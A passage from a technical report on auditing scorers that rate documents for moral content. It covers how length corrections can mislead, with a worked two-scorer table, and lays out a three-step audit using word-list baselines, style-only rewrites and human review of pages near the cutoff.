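The published rankings changed in a similar way. The smallest model scored highest in three of five model families before the correction, and the largest scored highest in four of the five afterwards. *MoReBench* suggests that small models write out more of the intermediate steps that meet the criteria. If so, the correction discounted reasoning that was actually present. That is defensible for a benchmark meant to reward conciseness, which is how Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) describe the corrected version in *MoReBench*, their summary for the company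 Scale. But a value score has no such reason to divide by length, because describing a kind act at length doesn't make it less kind.

Subtracting a correlation found in the corpus can go just as wrong. Suppose that documents twice as long deserve 0.20 more points on average because they contain more moral substance. Two scorers rate the same corpus.

| Points per doubling of length | Scorer A | Scorer B |
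|---|---|---|
| Response to the additional substance | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Response to length alone | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Total increase seen in the corpus | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Increase when only padding is added | 0.05 | 0.15 |

An analyst who sees only the corpus would subtract 0.25 points per doubling of length from both scorers' results. A document of 3,200 words is four doublings longer than one of 200 words and deserves 0.8 more points on average. Scorer A gives it 1.0 more, and the analyst's correction reduces that to zero, so an error of 0.2 becomes an error of 0.8. The padding test shows that the right amount to subtract from Scorer A is 0.05 per doubling, which leaves the correct 0.8. Subtracting 0.15 per doubling from Scorer B removes the length effect but leaves only 0.4 of the 0.8 points, because a length correction can't add credit for substance that the original scores didn't reflect.

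Adding human ratings of substance to the regression would help, but if the ratings are noisy, the regression still attributes some of the effect of substance to length, and the correction is still too large. Rewriting avoids this problem because both versions have the same substance.

The padding test assumes that the scorer treats padding like any other words. If the scorer reacts to repetition instead, a correction based on word count would wrongly adjust long documents that contain no repetition. A developer can test for this by checking whether the corrected scores match human ratings on the versions that add new substance.

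### A short audit

An audit can combine three methods used in this report. The suggested sample sizes are for a scorer that rates documents from 0 to 5, where higher is better.

1. **Word-list baseline.** Score 5,000 random documents, including some that earlier filters discarded. Measure each one's density of virtue and vice words, its length and its spelling mistakes, and test how well these predict the score on held-out documents, separately for each register. This takes almost no human time. It can't show that the scorer takes a shortcut, but it suggests which features to test first.
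2. **Style-only rewrites.** Choose the three most suspicious features and rewrite 400 documents for each, using the double rewrite from RATE. Have people check blind that the substance survived. Also rewrite some documents to change the conduct and keep the style, and report the effects separately for good and bad documents.
3. **Documents near the threshold.** Have people rate 100 documents that scored just above the cutoff and 100 just below it, without telling them which are which.

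The second step determines how wide a band of scores to examine in the third. If moral language raises scores by 0.3 and the cutoff is 3, it could change the decision for pages scoring between 2.7 and 3.3. If 12% of a 100-million-page corpus falls in that band, the shortcut could affect decisions about up to 12 million pages. Whole-number scores can't identify these pages, so the auditor should use unrounded scores if they are available.

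Even a good scorer makes mistakes close to a cutoff, so which pages it gets wrong matters more than how many. Suppose readers would reject 30 of the 100 pages just above the cutoff and keep 30 of the 100 just below it. If 24 of the wrongly kept pages are polished but only 8 of the wrongly dropped ones are, the scorer probably rates polished pages too highly. If the two counts are close, the mistakes probably have other causes.

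Most of the work is reading. It takes about 100 hours with two readers per document, at two minutes for each rewritten pair and three for each page near the threshold, plus the time for the conduct rewrites. If the audit finds a shortcut, the developer can try a correction and repeat the second step on new documents. The correction is worth keeping if the style effect shrinks and the scorer still separates good conduct from bad as well as before.
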